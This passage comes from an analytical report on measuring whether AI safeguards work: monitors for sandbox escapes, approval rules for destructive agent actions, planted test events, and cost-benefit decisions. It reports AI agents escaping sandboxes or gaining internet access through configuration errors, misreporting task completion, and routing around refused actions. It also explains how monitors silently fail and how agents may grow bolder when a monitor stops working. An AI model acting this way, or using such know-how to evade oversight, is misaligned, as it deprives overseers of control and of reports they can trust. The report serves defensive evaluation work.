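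The weighted total is 0.010. Dividing it by 1,000 outputs gives the correct rate of 10 failures per million outputs. A thousand outputs from the original model would have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

The method goes wrong when the altered model rarely or never produces some form of failure. If it produced form B only once in a million outputs, nearly every batch of 1,000 would contain no cases of B, and the estimate would be 8 in a million. About one batch in 1,000 would contain a single case, with a weight of 2, and its estimate would be 200 times too high. This error can be especially misleading when judging a safeguard. If a fix removes form A but leaves B alone, the true reduction is 80%, but an evaluator whose altered model never produces B would report 100%.

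Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, search for an altered model that fails often without concentrating on a few kinds of failure. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. They tested it on two small models. The events were mostly appearances of a particular word, chosen because they could calculate its true probability, which they could not do for an event such as a sandbox escape.

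*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's failure rate before and after safety fine-tuning, a safeguard that trains the model further to make a failure rarer. Fine-tuning shifts the probability of each next token. The method reverses that shift and continues past the original model until failures are common. It uses about 1,000 graded outputs at that point to measure the failure rate and how steeply the rate's logarithm is changing, then extends the logarithm in a straight line back to the original and fine-tuned models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a rate measured by brute force, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

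The straight-line estimate was most useful when the altered model did not produce the same failures as the real one. On one coding task where the two models had no failures in common, reweighting gave about 1% of the true failure rate, and on another it gave 11 times the true rate. The straight-line estimates for those tasks were 1.3 and 0.9 times the true rate. When the altered model reproduced nearly all the real failures, reweighting was usually closer to the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only short pieces of code written by one model, Qwen3-8B.

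Their method also cannot show that the training did nothing or made matters worse. It gives an estimate only when failures become more common as it reverses the training, so every estimate shows the fine-tuned model as safer than the original. It can still help to measure an improvement that other evidence has established.

Another family of methods breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If 1% of partly written outputs reach a first warning stage, 1% of those reach a second, and 1% of those end in failure, the overall rate is one in a million, yet a few thousand samples at each stage are enough to estimate it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals, make extra copies of the outputs that seem likely to fail, and drop some of the others. They weight each output to keep the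 total probability correct, so the estimate is right on average even if the signal used to choose outputs predicts failure poorly, although a poor signal wastes effort. The method doesn't require changing the model, and the evaluator can reuse the same outputs if the definition of failure changes.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply a similar idea to a model's internal activity, in models of one to four layers. They note that importance sampling over inputs often finds no failures for the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero, which is no more reassuring than a short period without incidents. A rival method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Overestimating may be the safer error when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but in the arm without the safeguard it makes the safeguard look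 better than it is.

### Tests, agents and attackers

Simulated conversations seem to avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 also rarely mentioned in its reasoning, in either real or simulated conversations, that it might be under evaluation. This is good evidence for ordinary chats, but weaker for agents, because they can probe their surroundings.

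Simulating an agent's work also requires simulating its tools. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 records of its employees' coding work. Another model simulated the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network connections. Without these aids, a model judging realism misidentified the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones.

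That result supports simulating routine coding, but sandbox escapes are harder to simulate. A model playing a package server can imitate the server's past answers. If an agent attacks the server in a new way, the model has no past answer to imitate, so its response may be wrong about whether the attack would succeed. Simulation is therefore better for estimating how often agents attack than how often they succeed. An evaluator can estimate the attack rate in simulation and have engineers test the defences separately in an isolated copy of the real sandbox.

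Rates from ordinary chats are a poor substitute for agent data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. But across the models they tested, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task was finished.

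Attackers pose a different problem because they respond to the safeguard. Recorded conversations contain attacks on the old system, and Jones and colleagues likewise assume that attackers do not adapt. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of recorded attacks. An attacker who tries ten rewordings, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. Simulating the filter on old traffic can show how it affects ordinary users and unsophisticated misuse, but measuring its effect on determined attackers requires people or models that keep trying to defeat it.

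## Testing a safeguard that never fires

Replay and simulation give a safeguard failures to act on. In ordinary use it may go for months without acting at all, and the operator then has to work out what the silence means. A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard ought to act, such as an agent's attempt to escape its sandbox. If a monitor that watches for escapes has never raised an alarm, there are several possible reasons:

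- Agents seldom try to escape, so no demands have come.
- The monitor deters demands, because agents or users who know about it do not try.
- Another layer stops the attempts first. AISI introduced live monitoring together with other controls, so if its monitor stays quiet, one of those could be the reason.
- The monitor is broken, or it cannot recognise the demands that came.

Let *d* be the average number of demands that reach the safeguard in a period, and *q* the probability that it detects each one. On average it will fire *d* × *q* times and miss *d* × (1 − *q*) demands. If demands arrive independently, the probability that it never fires is

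e^(−dq)

The probability of a silent year depends only on the product of *d* and *q*. A monitor that detects every demand and faces one a year has a 37% chance of a silent year. So does a monitor that detects 1% of demands and faces 100 a year, but it misses nearly all of them. Waiting longer does not distinguish the two cases, because a longer silence only shows that the product is small. The evaluator needs separate evidence about *d* or *q*.

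### Rules that could never have fired

Computer security offers some evidence of how often silent safeguards are broken. Many organisations use security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects logs from their computers and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) describes a study by CardinalOps, a security vendor, of more than 13,000 such rules in hundreds of working systems. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire because of problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that this was an improvement on 2024.

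Picus, another vendor, linked half of all rule failures to log collection problems (The Hacker News, *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them*, 2025). Vendors have an interest in finding such faults, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But a practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for the security training organisation SANS, also describes teams writing rules for logs that lack the right fields. No entry ever matches such a rule, but nothing looks wrong from outside because the logs still arrive and the software still runs.

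In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had more than 18,000 rules for monitoring its networks and over 4,000 more for blocking traffic. It needed a current security certificate for each site to inspect encrypted web traffic, and the certificate for its online dispute portal had expired in November 2016. Attackers broke in through the portal in May 2017. Eleven weeks later, on 29 July, the security team installed a new certificate and immediately noticed suspicious traffic.

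The 13% figure can serve as a starting probability that a rule is broken. The table shows how that probability should change after a year in which the rule never fires, depending on how often a working rule would have fired.

| Firings expected from a working rule | Chance that a working rule stays silent | Chance that a silent rule is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 29% |
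| 3 | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 96% |

A year without alerts is almost no evidence of whether a rule works if a working rule would hardly ever fire. But if similar deployments see five real alerts a year and this one sees none, a fault is by far the most likely explanation, unless something else is preventing the situations that should trigger the rule.

### Reading firings and incidents together

The incident record adds information that the safeguard's own log lacks.

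| | No incidents | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard fires | Demands are coming and it stops at least some, if the firings are genuine | It works in part, and the two counts give a rough detection rate |
| The safeguard never fires | Any of the reasons for silence is possible | It is missing demands, or they come by a route it does not cover |

Someone has to confirm that the safeguard blocked dangerous actions before firings without incidents can count as the best result. The log looks the same whether a monitor blocked 20 harmless actions or 20 escapes.

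When there are both genuine firings and incidents, the detection rate is the number of genuine firings divided by genuine firings plus misses. With 18 genuine firings and two incidents, the rate is 90%, provided that every miss led to an incident that somebody noticed. If only one miss in ten leads to a noticed incident, two incidents imply about 20 misses, and the rate is about 47%.

An incident that doesn't trigger the safeguard is the clearest warning that it may not work. A monitor that detects 90% of the events it should catch would miss two independent ones in a row 1% of the time, so two incidents without an alarm strongly suggest a fault or a gap in coverage.

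At the Buncefield oil depot in England, nobody discovered that a safeguard was broken until it was needed. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol. Staff followed the level on a gauge, and an independent switch was meant to shut down the operation if the tank overfilled. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable. The petrol overflowed, and its vapour exploded the next morning. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but nobody had fitted one. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield, 11 December 2005* explains that the supplier had not told the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator how important the padlock was.

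### Planting a demand

An operator can test whether a safeguard responds by planting artificial events that it ought to catch, rather than waiting for a real one. The rule of three applies to missed test events as well as to incidents, so if the safeguard catches all 59 of 59 planted events, the operator can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 95%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 events with no misses. If the safeguard misses one event, the operator needs 93 in all to support the claim of 95% detection.

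These figures hold only for events like the planted ones, and only if the events differ enough to count as separate tests. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same AI monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

The test event should also enter the system where a real one would. Pasting a suspicious transcript straight into a monitor tests whether the monitor flags it, but skips log collection, where Picus found half the failures. It is better to stage the event in a sealed run and let its logs reach the monitor by the normal route.

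Testing a safeguard can leave it disabled. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concerns tank switches that engineers test by raising a lever to simulate a high liquid level. If they do not return the lever to its proper position and lock it there, the switch can be disabled in normal use and still appear to work in every test. An AI operator runs a similar risk if engineers put a monitor into a test mode and forget to restore the usual settings.

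### What airports learned from fake threats

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake, and if so the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

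In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Their hit rate on the planted images was higher and rose to around 90%. A manager who relied on the planted images would have expected screeners to miss about one real item in ten, but they missed about one in five.

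A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images still had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted events may therefore be better for showing which safeguard is weaker, or whether one is getting worse, than for estimating the true detection rate.

A safeguard may not have a single true detection rate, because detection can vary with the difficulty of the test. Under the study's published model, a screener with an average score looking for a gun at the reference checkpoint would pass about 82% of the simplest covert tests, 61% of harder ones and 35% of the hardest. The overall figure of 79% partly reflects how many tests of each kind the airport chose to run. For the same reason, an AI operator should report separate detection rates for obvious and subtle misbehaviour.

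The planted images may have been too easy to spot, for two reasons. Some may have looked unrealistic, as screeners judged about a third of such images to be in earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues. Screeners may also have learned to recognise particular images, because the airport reported replacing at least 10% of them a year, so many could have stayed in use for several years. The hit rate rose over the four years, but we can't tell from the data how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. An AI operator would face the same doubt if it planted the same 50 transcripts every month while engineers adjusted the monitor until it caught them all.

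As scores rose, the tests also became worse at distinguishing between screeners. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, the same reliability required 189 images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

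Planting events can also change the performance it measures. People tend to overlook targets that rarely appear, and showing fake threats in 2.9% of bags makes targets less rare. Staff who read a safeguard's alerts may lose concentration in the same way, although the software does not, and planted events could help keep them attentive. But planted events could do harm if staff begin to treat alerts as drills. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that no image was there. They recommend keeping covert tests as well.

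The testing programme needs checking too. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some airports' results from planted images were not reaching the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) national database, because software was incompatible and uploads were not automatic. Another GAO audit, described by HSToday, covered TSA's checks on its baggage scanners. TSA staff cannot use live explosives in an airport, so they test image quality with the manufacturer's kit, but TSA had not validated the kit as a measure of detection. An AI operator cannot let an agent attack a real company either, but it can run a complete attack inside a sealed copy of a company's systems and check whether the monitor does as well there as it does on planted events.

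### How often to test

Engineers periodically test emergency valves and shutdown systems because a fault can stay hidden until the equipment is needed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of an undetected fault grows until somebody finds and repairs it.

If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and the interval between tests is *T*, the chance that the safeguard is broken starts at zero after a successful test and climbs to about λ*T* just before the next. The average over the interval is half of that:

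average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* applies the formula to a valve with invented failure rates. The valve develops 0.016 hidden faults a year, and engineers can test it fully only when the plant shuts down every four years. The average probability that it fails when needed is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 3.2%. A partial test every three months would detect some types of fault, which occur at a rate of 0.009 a year, and lower the average to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because the other faults would still go unnoticed for up to four years.

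Suppose an AI monitor detects 95% of demands while it is working, but a change such as a new log format or an expired password silently disables it twice a year on average.

| Test interval | Probability monitor is broken, by the formula | Exact probability | Demands missed for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 100% | 57% | 59% |
| Quarter | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| Month | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Week | 2% | 2% | 7% |
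| Day | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |

The simple formula works only when λ*T* is small, so it fails for the yearly test. Testing monthly instead of yearly prevents most of the misses. Going from weekly to daily tests helps much less, because by then most misses happen while the monitor is working, and the same effort would do more good improving detection.

When a test finds a single device broken, the device has been broken for about half the interval between tests, on average. Because it could have failed at any point since the last successful test, the operator should search everything recorded since then for incidents it may have missed.

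### Where the formula breaks down for software

Proof-test arithmetic usually assumes that hidden faults arrive at a constant rate and that the system is "as good as new" after each test (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*). Software tends to break when somebody changes something, rather than wearing out as a valve does, so a monitor might run for a year without trouble and fail on the day of an update. Testing after every change is therefore at least as important as testing on a schedule. Anthropic asks its outside testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no unwanted connection, so the check happens each time the sandbox is used.

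A monitor that passed every test on one model's behaviour may still miss the same misconduct by a successor that acts or explains itself differently. Restoring the monitor to its original condition would not help, because no part of it has failed. The operator has to plant new test events based on the new model's behaviour.

*Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) describes another common assumption, that a test reveals every hidden fault, as overly optimistic for many applications, because provoking a real process upset is often impractical or dangerous. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a full test would destroy. The tests an AI operator can run safely may likewise omit the attacks that matter most.

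Copies of a safeguard may fail together. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors that are tested yearly, at least two of which must work. If 10% of each sensor's faults affect all three at once, those shared faults account for nearly nine-tenths of the system's probability of failure. Three AI monitors built on the same underlying model could easily share more than 10% of their blind spots.

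Finally, the average probability of failure on demand is useful only if demands are much rarer than tests. Otherwise, as HSE points out, a real demand is likely to reveal the fault before a test does. The average also assumes that a fault in the safeguard doesn't make demands more frequent. That is reasonable for a switch on a petrol tank, but an agent or attacker who notices that a monitor has stopped responding might become bolder. The probability of failure on demand would then be higher than the average over time.

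### Looking below the alarm threshold

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and raise an alarm only when the score passes a threshold. An operator can lower the threshold in log-only mode, which interrupts no one, and have people read the newly flagged runs. If they find real escape attempts just below the old threshold, it was too high. If they find only harmless oddities, real attempts may be rare, or the monitor may be giving them very low scores. If a million runs produce no scores, the monitor is probably receiving no data.

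Cases with low scores need an independent audit, because a monitor may give low scores to events it should catch. Suppose a monitor has correctly flagged 16 escape attempts in 100,000 runs. Reviewers read the 1,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores and find four more attempts, so the detection rate is at most 80%. They then read 300 of the remaining runs at random and find none. Up to 1% of those remaining runs could still contain attempts, which would mean nearly 1,000 missed attempts and a detection rate far below 80%. Reviewers have a better chance of finding missed attempts if they concentrate on runs that look risky by some measure the monitor does not use, such as unusual network traffic.

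Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, using automated monitors to search the transcripts of unreleased models for escapes and faulty sandboxes. Among runs inside the company's sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources that should have been off limits. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

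An audit also has to include runs that the monitor never sees. A monitor that covers 70% of runs and detects 95% of the demands in them detects about 67% of all demands, if demands are equally common in covered and uncovered runs. Planting events only in the covered runs would not reveal this gap. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside an AI developer test six claims about its monitoring. The first concerns coverage, and the second is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred.

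### Measuring deterrence

Neither planted events nor audits measure how many attempts a safeguard deters. In a hypothetical simulation, agents try to escape in 20 of 1,000 runs without a monitor, and in two of 1,000 when they know one is present. The monitor detects half of the attempts. It would score 50% on planted events, but successful escapes fall from 20 to one, or by 95%. Even a broken monitor would prevent 90% of escapes as long as the agents believed it worked.

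An evaluator can measure a safeguard's deterrent effect only by removing the safeguard, or at least the agents' knowledge of it, and counting attempts. For serious harms, the test should run in a sealed environment. It should also last long enough for behaviour to adjust, because people used to a rule may keep following it for a while after it is gone. A trial that ends within days could find no difference and lead the operator to scrap a safeguard that was working.

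### Alarms that people dismiss

A safeguard can also fire correctly and still have no effect. In 2026, while working on faulty reinforcement learning environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments, which calls for a better monitor, but the dismissed flags call for a better review process. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. It does not say how many correct flags the reviewers dismissed.

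Reviewers may understandably dismiss genuine flags when most flags are false. If one flag in 20 is genuine, a reviewer who rejects all of them without reading is right 95% of the time. A demand leads to action only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer upholds the flag, so the chance of action is the product of those two probabilities. If the monitor catches 95% of demands and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of genuine flags, only about 67% of demands lead to action.

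An operator can estimate such losses by mixing a random sample of dismissed flags with upheld ones and giving them to a second reviewer who does not know the first decisions. Suppose reviewers correctly upheld 100 flags and dismissed 400, and the second reviewer finds that five of 50 sampled dismissals were genuine. Then about 40 of the 400 were probably genuine, and staff acted on only 100 of 140 correct warnings, or 71%. Because the sample is small, the number wrongly dismissed could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 87. Planted events can also measure these losses if the test continues after the alarm. The test should count as passed only when somebody stops the run or withdraws the faulty environment.

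## Deciding whether to keep, change or remove the safeguard

The company with 200 deployments now has to decide whether its approval rule is worth the cost. Suppose each destructive action costs $100,000. At the deployment that had four such actions before the rule and one afterwards, the rule costs $80,000 a quarter in staff time.

| Comparison | Expected without the rule | Prevented | Damage avoided | After paying for the rule |
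|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the previous quarter | 4 | 3 | $300,000 | $220,000 gain |
| With the empirical Bayes estimate | 1.43 | 0.6 | $60,000 | $20,000 loss |

The second row uses the corrected index of 0.58, meaning the rule prevented 42% of the 1.43 actions expected without it. To break even, it would have to prevent 0.8 actions per quarter, an index of 0.44.

The range around the index was wide, from below zero to about 1.65. At the low end the rule avoids $143,000 of damage a quarter, and at the high end it adds $93,000. The company therefore cannot be confident that the rule loses money. But keeping the rule while waiting for a statistically significant result costs $80,000 a quarter.

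Whether the rule is worth keeping can depend on whether deployments share the cost of reviewers. Across the 16 deployments with two or more destructive actions, the rule prevented an estimated 7.5 such actions in a quarter, worth about $750,000. At $80,000 per deployment, it would cost $1.28 million and lose money. If one team of reviewers could serve all 16 for $480,000, it would pay for itself.

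The company could also change the rule to require approval only for commands that cannot be undone. Suppose this keeps three-quarters of the benefit at a quarter of the cost. At the original deployment, the narrower rule would avoid $45,000 of damage at a cost of $20,000, which is better than either keeping the full rule or removing it.

### A small chance of a far larger loss

Suppose one destructive action in 100 permanently erases data and costs $10 million. The average cost of a destructive action then rises from $100,000 to $199,000. At that average, the full rule avoids about $118,000 of damage a quarter, so it is worth keeping.

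The company cannot tell from its own records whether this figure is right. Its whole fleet took about 80 destructive actions in the quarter, and if one in 100 were catastrophic, it would still have a 45% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, 80 actions without a catastrophe are consistent with a true catastrophic share of up to about 4%. The safeguard breaks even at 0.35%, or one in 290, which is well within that range.

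This argument can justify almost any safeguard if the imagined loss is large enough, so the evaluator should check that the safeguard would prevent that particular loss. An approval rule would not stop an agent that bypasses the approval step. A cheaper measure may also remove the problem. If tested backups would reduce the $10 million loss to an ordinary $100,000 one, the company should buy the backups, and the full approval rule is again not justified.

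Estimates of the harm an incident causes should include harm to outsiders. A laboratory whose agent breaks into another company's servers may lose little itself, so a calculation based only on its own losses would undervalue the safeguard.

### When another test is worth its price

A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the approval rule either prevents 80% of destructive actions or does nothing, and the company first thought these equally likely. Allowing for uncertainty about the deployment's underlying rate, the chance of seeing one later destructive action was about 20% if the rule works and 32% if it does nothing. Seeing one therefore lowers the probability that the rule works to about 40%.

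At the original cost per incident, the rule avoids $114,000 of damage a quarter if it works, for a net gain of $34,000. If it does nothing, the company loses $80,000. Keeping it makes sense only if it has at least a 70% chance of working, so at 40% the company should remove it.

A perfect test would have a 40% chance of showing that the rule is worth $137,000 over the next year, so the company should pay up to $55,000 for it. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time is worth about $30,000, because it would occasionally lead the company to drop a good rule or keep a useless one. A replay study might well cost less than that.

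Running the rule for another quarter to gather more evidence would not be worth the expected net cost of $34,000. Even a quarter with no destructive actions would raise the probability that the rule works to only about 68%, just short of the 70% needed. Two such quarters would be enough, but the company would have to pay for the rule in both.

### What monitoring costs

The same calculation applies to monitoring, but the compute required grows with use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it), not 20% of all the company's computing. The figure varies a good deal between kinds of training and evaluation.

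Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a month on inference that it monitors, so monitoring costs $24 million a year. If the laboratory would have a serious incident every two years without monitoring, and monitoring prevents 90% of them, the monitoring pays for itself when an incident costs more than $53 million. If it would have an incident only every ten years without monitoring, the break-even cost rises to $267 million.

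These averages can hide wasteful spending at the margin. If half the monitoring budget would prevent 80% of incidents, the first $12 million prevents 0.4 incidents a year and the second $12 million prevents only 0.05 more. The second $12 million is then worth spending only if an incident costs more than $240 million.

A laboratory can often make such a cut without switching anything off. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then passes suspicious cases to increasingly expensive automated investigators. Raising the threshold for passing cases to the expensive stages would save money, and planted events could show how many detections would be lost.

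Besides computing costs, OpenAI reports that moving work into more secure environments has brought great cost and delay to its research. An evaluator should count this delay separately from the cost of monitoring, because cancelling the monitor would not recover the lost time.

### Combining evidence without counting it twice

Counts, replays, simulations and planted tests mostly measure different things, so an evaluator should first work out where each one belongs.

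| Evidence | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected before-and-after counts | Overall effect in real use | Which part of the safeguard caused it |
| Simulated use | How often agents attempt the harmful action | Whether an attempt would succeed against real systems |
| Planted tests | Whether the safeguard and its reviewers respond | Attempts unlike the planted ones, and deterrence |
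| Replays | What agents do with and without the safeguard in a given situation | How often the situation arises |

Results about successive steps can be multiplied. Suppose planted tests show that the company's software asks for approval before 95% of destructive commands, and that reviewers refuse 70% of the requests they ought to refuse. In replays, agents accept the refusal 90% of the time and otherwise reach the same result by another route. The rule should then prevent

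0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 60%

of destructive actions. At the original deployment this is worth $86,000 a quarter, slightly more than the rule costs. The outcome record suggested 42%, but with so wide a range that it hardly conflicts. If the tests resemble real work, the company should rely mainly on them. The calculation also shows where to improve the rule, since the reviewers are its weakest part.

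Double counting occurs when several tests check the same thing and share the same weakness. Suppose the approval rule passes a replay, a simulation and a planted test. A rule that works would certainly pass each test, while one that is useless in practice would have a one-in-three chance of passing each. If those chances are independent, the three passes multiply the odds that the rule works by 27, raising the probability from 40% to 95%. But if engineers built all three tests from the incident that inspired the rule, a useless rule may pass all of them for the same reason. The odds then only triple, to 2:1, or a probability of 67%. The company would keep the rule at 95% but remove it at 67%.

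The true figure probably lies between the two. An additional test adds most when it could fail for a different reason.

An evaluator who relies on prior beliefs can also count the same evidence twice. This happens if engineers were optimistic about the rule because they had already seen the replay, and the evaluator starts from their optimism and then adds the replay as new evidence. Writing down a starting probability before the tests avoids this.

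When sources of evidence disagree, the evaluator should look for the cause before averaging them. If replays show a large benefit and the live record shows none, the company may have left the rule switched off in some deployments, or reviewers may be less careful in real work than in tests. Averaging the two results would suggest a moderate benefit that occurs in neither setting.

A safety case is one way to set out such reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and that can withstand challenge. Linking each claim to its evidence makes it easier to see, for example, that three claims rest on one transcript. OpenAI treats full safety cases for training as an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes them harder to construct than in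 aviation or nuclear power.

### When a sound mechanism is enough

Some safeguards deserve approval with almost no outcome data. For example, an agent with no route to the internet cannot use it to break into another company. OpenAI relied on this kind of safeguard when it resumed training its most advanced models in October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Engineers still need to check that the route is closed, but they can test this directly and repeatedly.

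Safeguards can fail in practice, as one did at OpenAI. In August the company described network controls designed so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. In September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company had only started to implement the August requirements, so the failure does not show that the finished design was unsound. But anyone who judged the safeguard by its design alone would have overestimated the protection in place.

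Deliberate attacks can find such faults sooner. OpenAI says the agents that attacked its containment found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

A few faults can also do disproportionate harm. Suppose 1% of environments have an open connection. Closing the other 99% should prevent about 99% of break-ins if agents cannot move between environments. But if agents share a service and search it for a way out, all of them may be able to use a single open path.

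A mechanism therefore justifies installing a safeguard immediately, but the operator still has to check that it is intact. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI's November arrangements combine a mechanism with such a check. Training runs offline, the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of giving the order. An operator can test the automatic stop with planted connections and the manual halt with timed drills.

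This reasoning supports physical and technical barriers much better than written instructions or extra training, which work only if the model responds as intended. The evaluator can find out whether it does only by watching what it does in practice.

### A one-page plan

People judge a safeguard more fairly if they decide what would count as failure before they see the results. The company could write the plan below on the day it extends the approval rule to the 16 deployments, with a shared team of reviewers costing $480,000 a quarter.

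| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target incident | An agent deletes or overwrites data without being asked. Count one per underlying fault, and search old and new logs the same way. |
| Reason for acting now | The 16 deployments had 38 incidents last quarter. List them, with the date of the decision. |
| Expected effect | A 60% cut, based on planted tests and replays. The rule must prevent 4.8 incidents a quarter to pay for itself. |
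| Exposure | Runs and hours in which an agent could delete data, recorded separately for each deployment from the day the rule starts there. |
| Comparison | The empirical Bayes estimate of 15.4 incidents a quarter, adjusted for exposure and for the trend in the other 184 deployments. |
| Tests | Replays with and without the rule, including variants its designers have not seen. Planted commands every month and after every software change. |
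| Side effects | Time spent on approvals, harmless commands refused, and work moved to agents without the rule. |
| Review date | After two quarters, by someone who did not design the rule. |
| Change the rule if | Reviewers approve more than 30% of planted destructive commands, or a narrower rule does nearly as well for less. |
| Remove the rule if | The 16 deployments have 22 or more incidents in the two quarters and no cheaper version would pay for itself. |

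The limit of 22 is based on costs. The company expects about 31 incidents in two quarters without the rule, and the rule has to prevent 9.6 of them to break even, which would leave about 21. The chance of reaching 22 is about 2% if the rule works as forecast, and the chance of staying below 22 is about 8% if it does nothing. A company that finds these error rates too high can lengthen the trial before it starts. If exposure or the general trend changes, the company should adjust the limit using the formula in the plan.

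When a safeguard is meant to prevent something that happens once in ten years, the plan should name failures that the operator can observe, such as a monitor missing more than 5% of planted escapes. Incidents are too rare for a limit on them to be useful. The plan could allow removal when the dangerous capability or connection no longer exists, or when tests with each control switched off in turn show that another control covers the same failures. It should not allow removal just because a year has passed without alarms.

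The plan should also include how the operator will remove the safeguard. Switching it to log-only mode in a random half of low-risk deployments lets the operator compare the two halves and easily reverse a mistake. For grave harms, the operator should first make this comparison in a sealed environment.

### What developers have committed to

Published AI safety frameworks contain little on how to check whether safeguards remain effective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score for checking that safeguards remain effective, 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less. No company showed that its measures against misuse were sufficient to meet its own thresholds,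 and the frameworks contained almost no measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a safeguard.

One commitment, made by Anthropic, came close to an evaluation plan. For models that need its stronger protections, the company promised to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk, and to review performance regularly. Google DeepMind said that monitoring after release might lead it to update its safeguards, but it did not commit to testing them periodically.

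These scores measure what companies promised in a particular document. They are good evidence of what outsiders could hold companies to at the time, but weak evidence of what the companies' engineers did, since a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also predates the incidents of summer 2026 and a new version of Anthropic's framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, is more specific about incidents. OpenAI commits to determining the root cause and taking steps towards longer-term solutions. It "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", but the framework sets no date for checking whether a solution worked and doesn't define what would count as failure. The framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.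 OpenAI could use that requirement to record what would show that a solution had failed.

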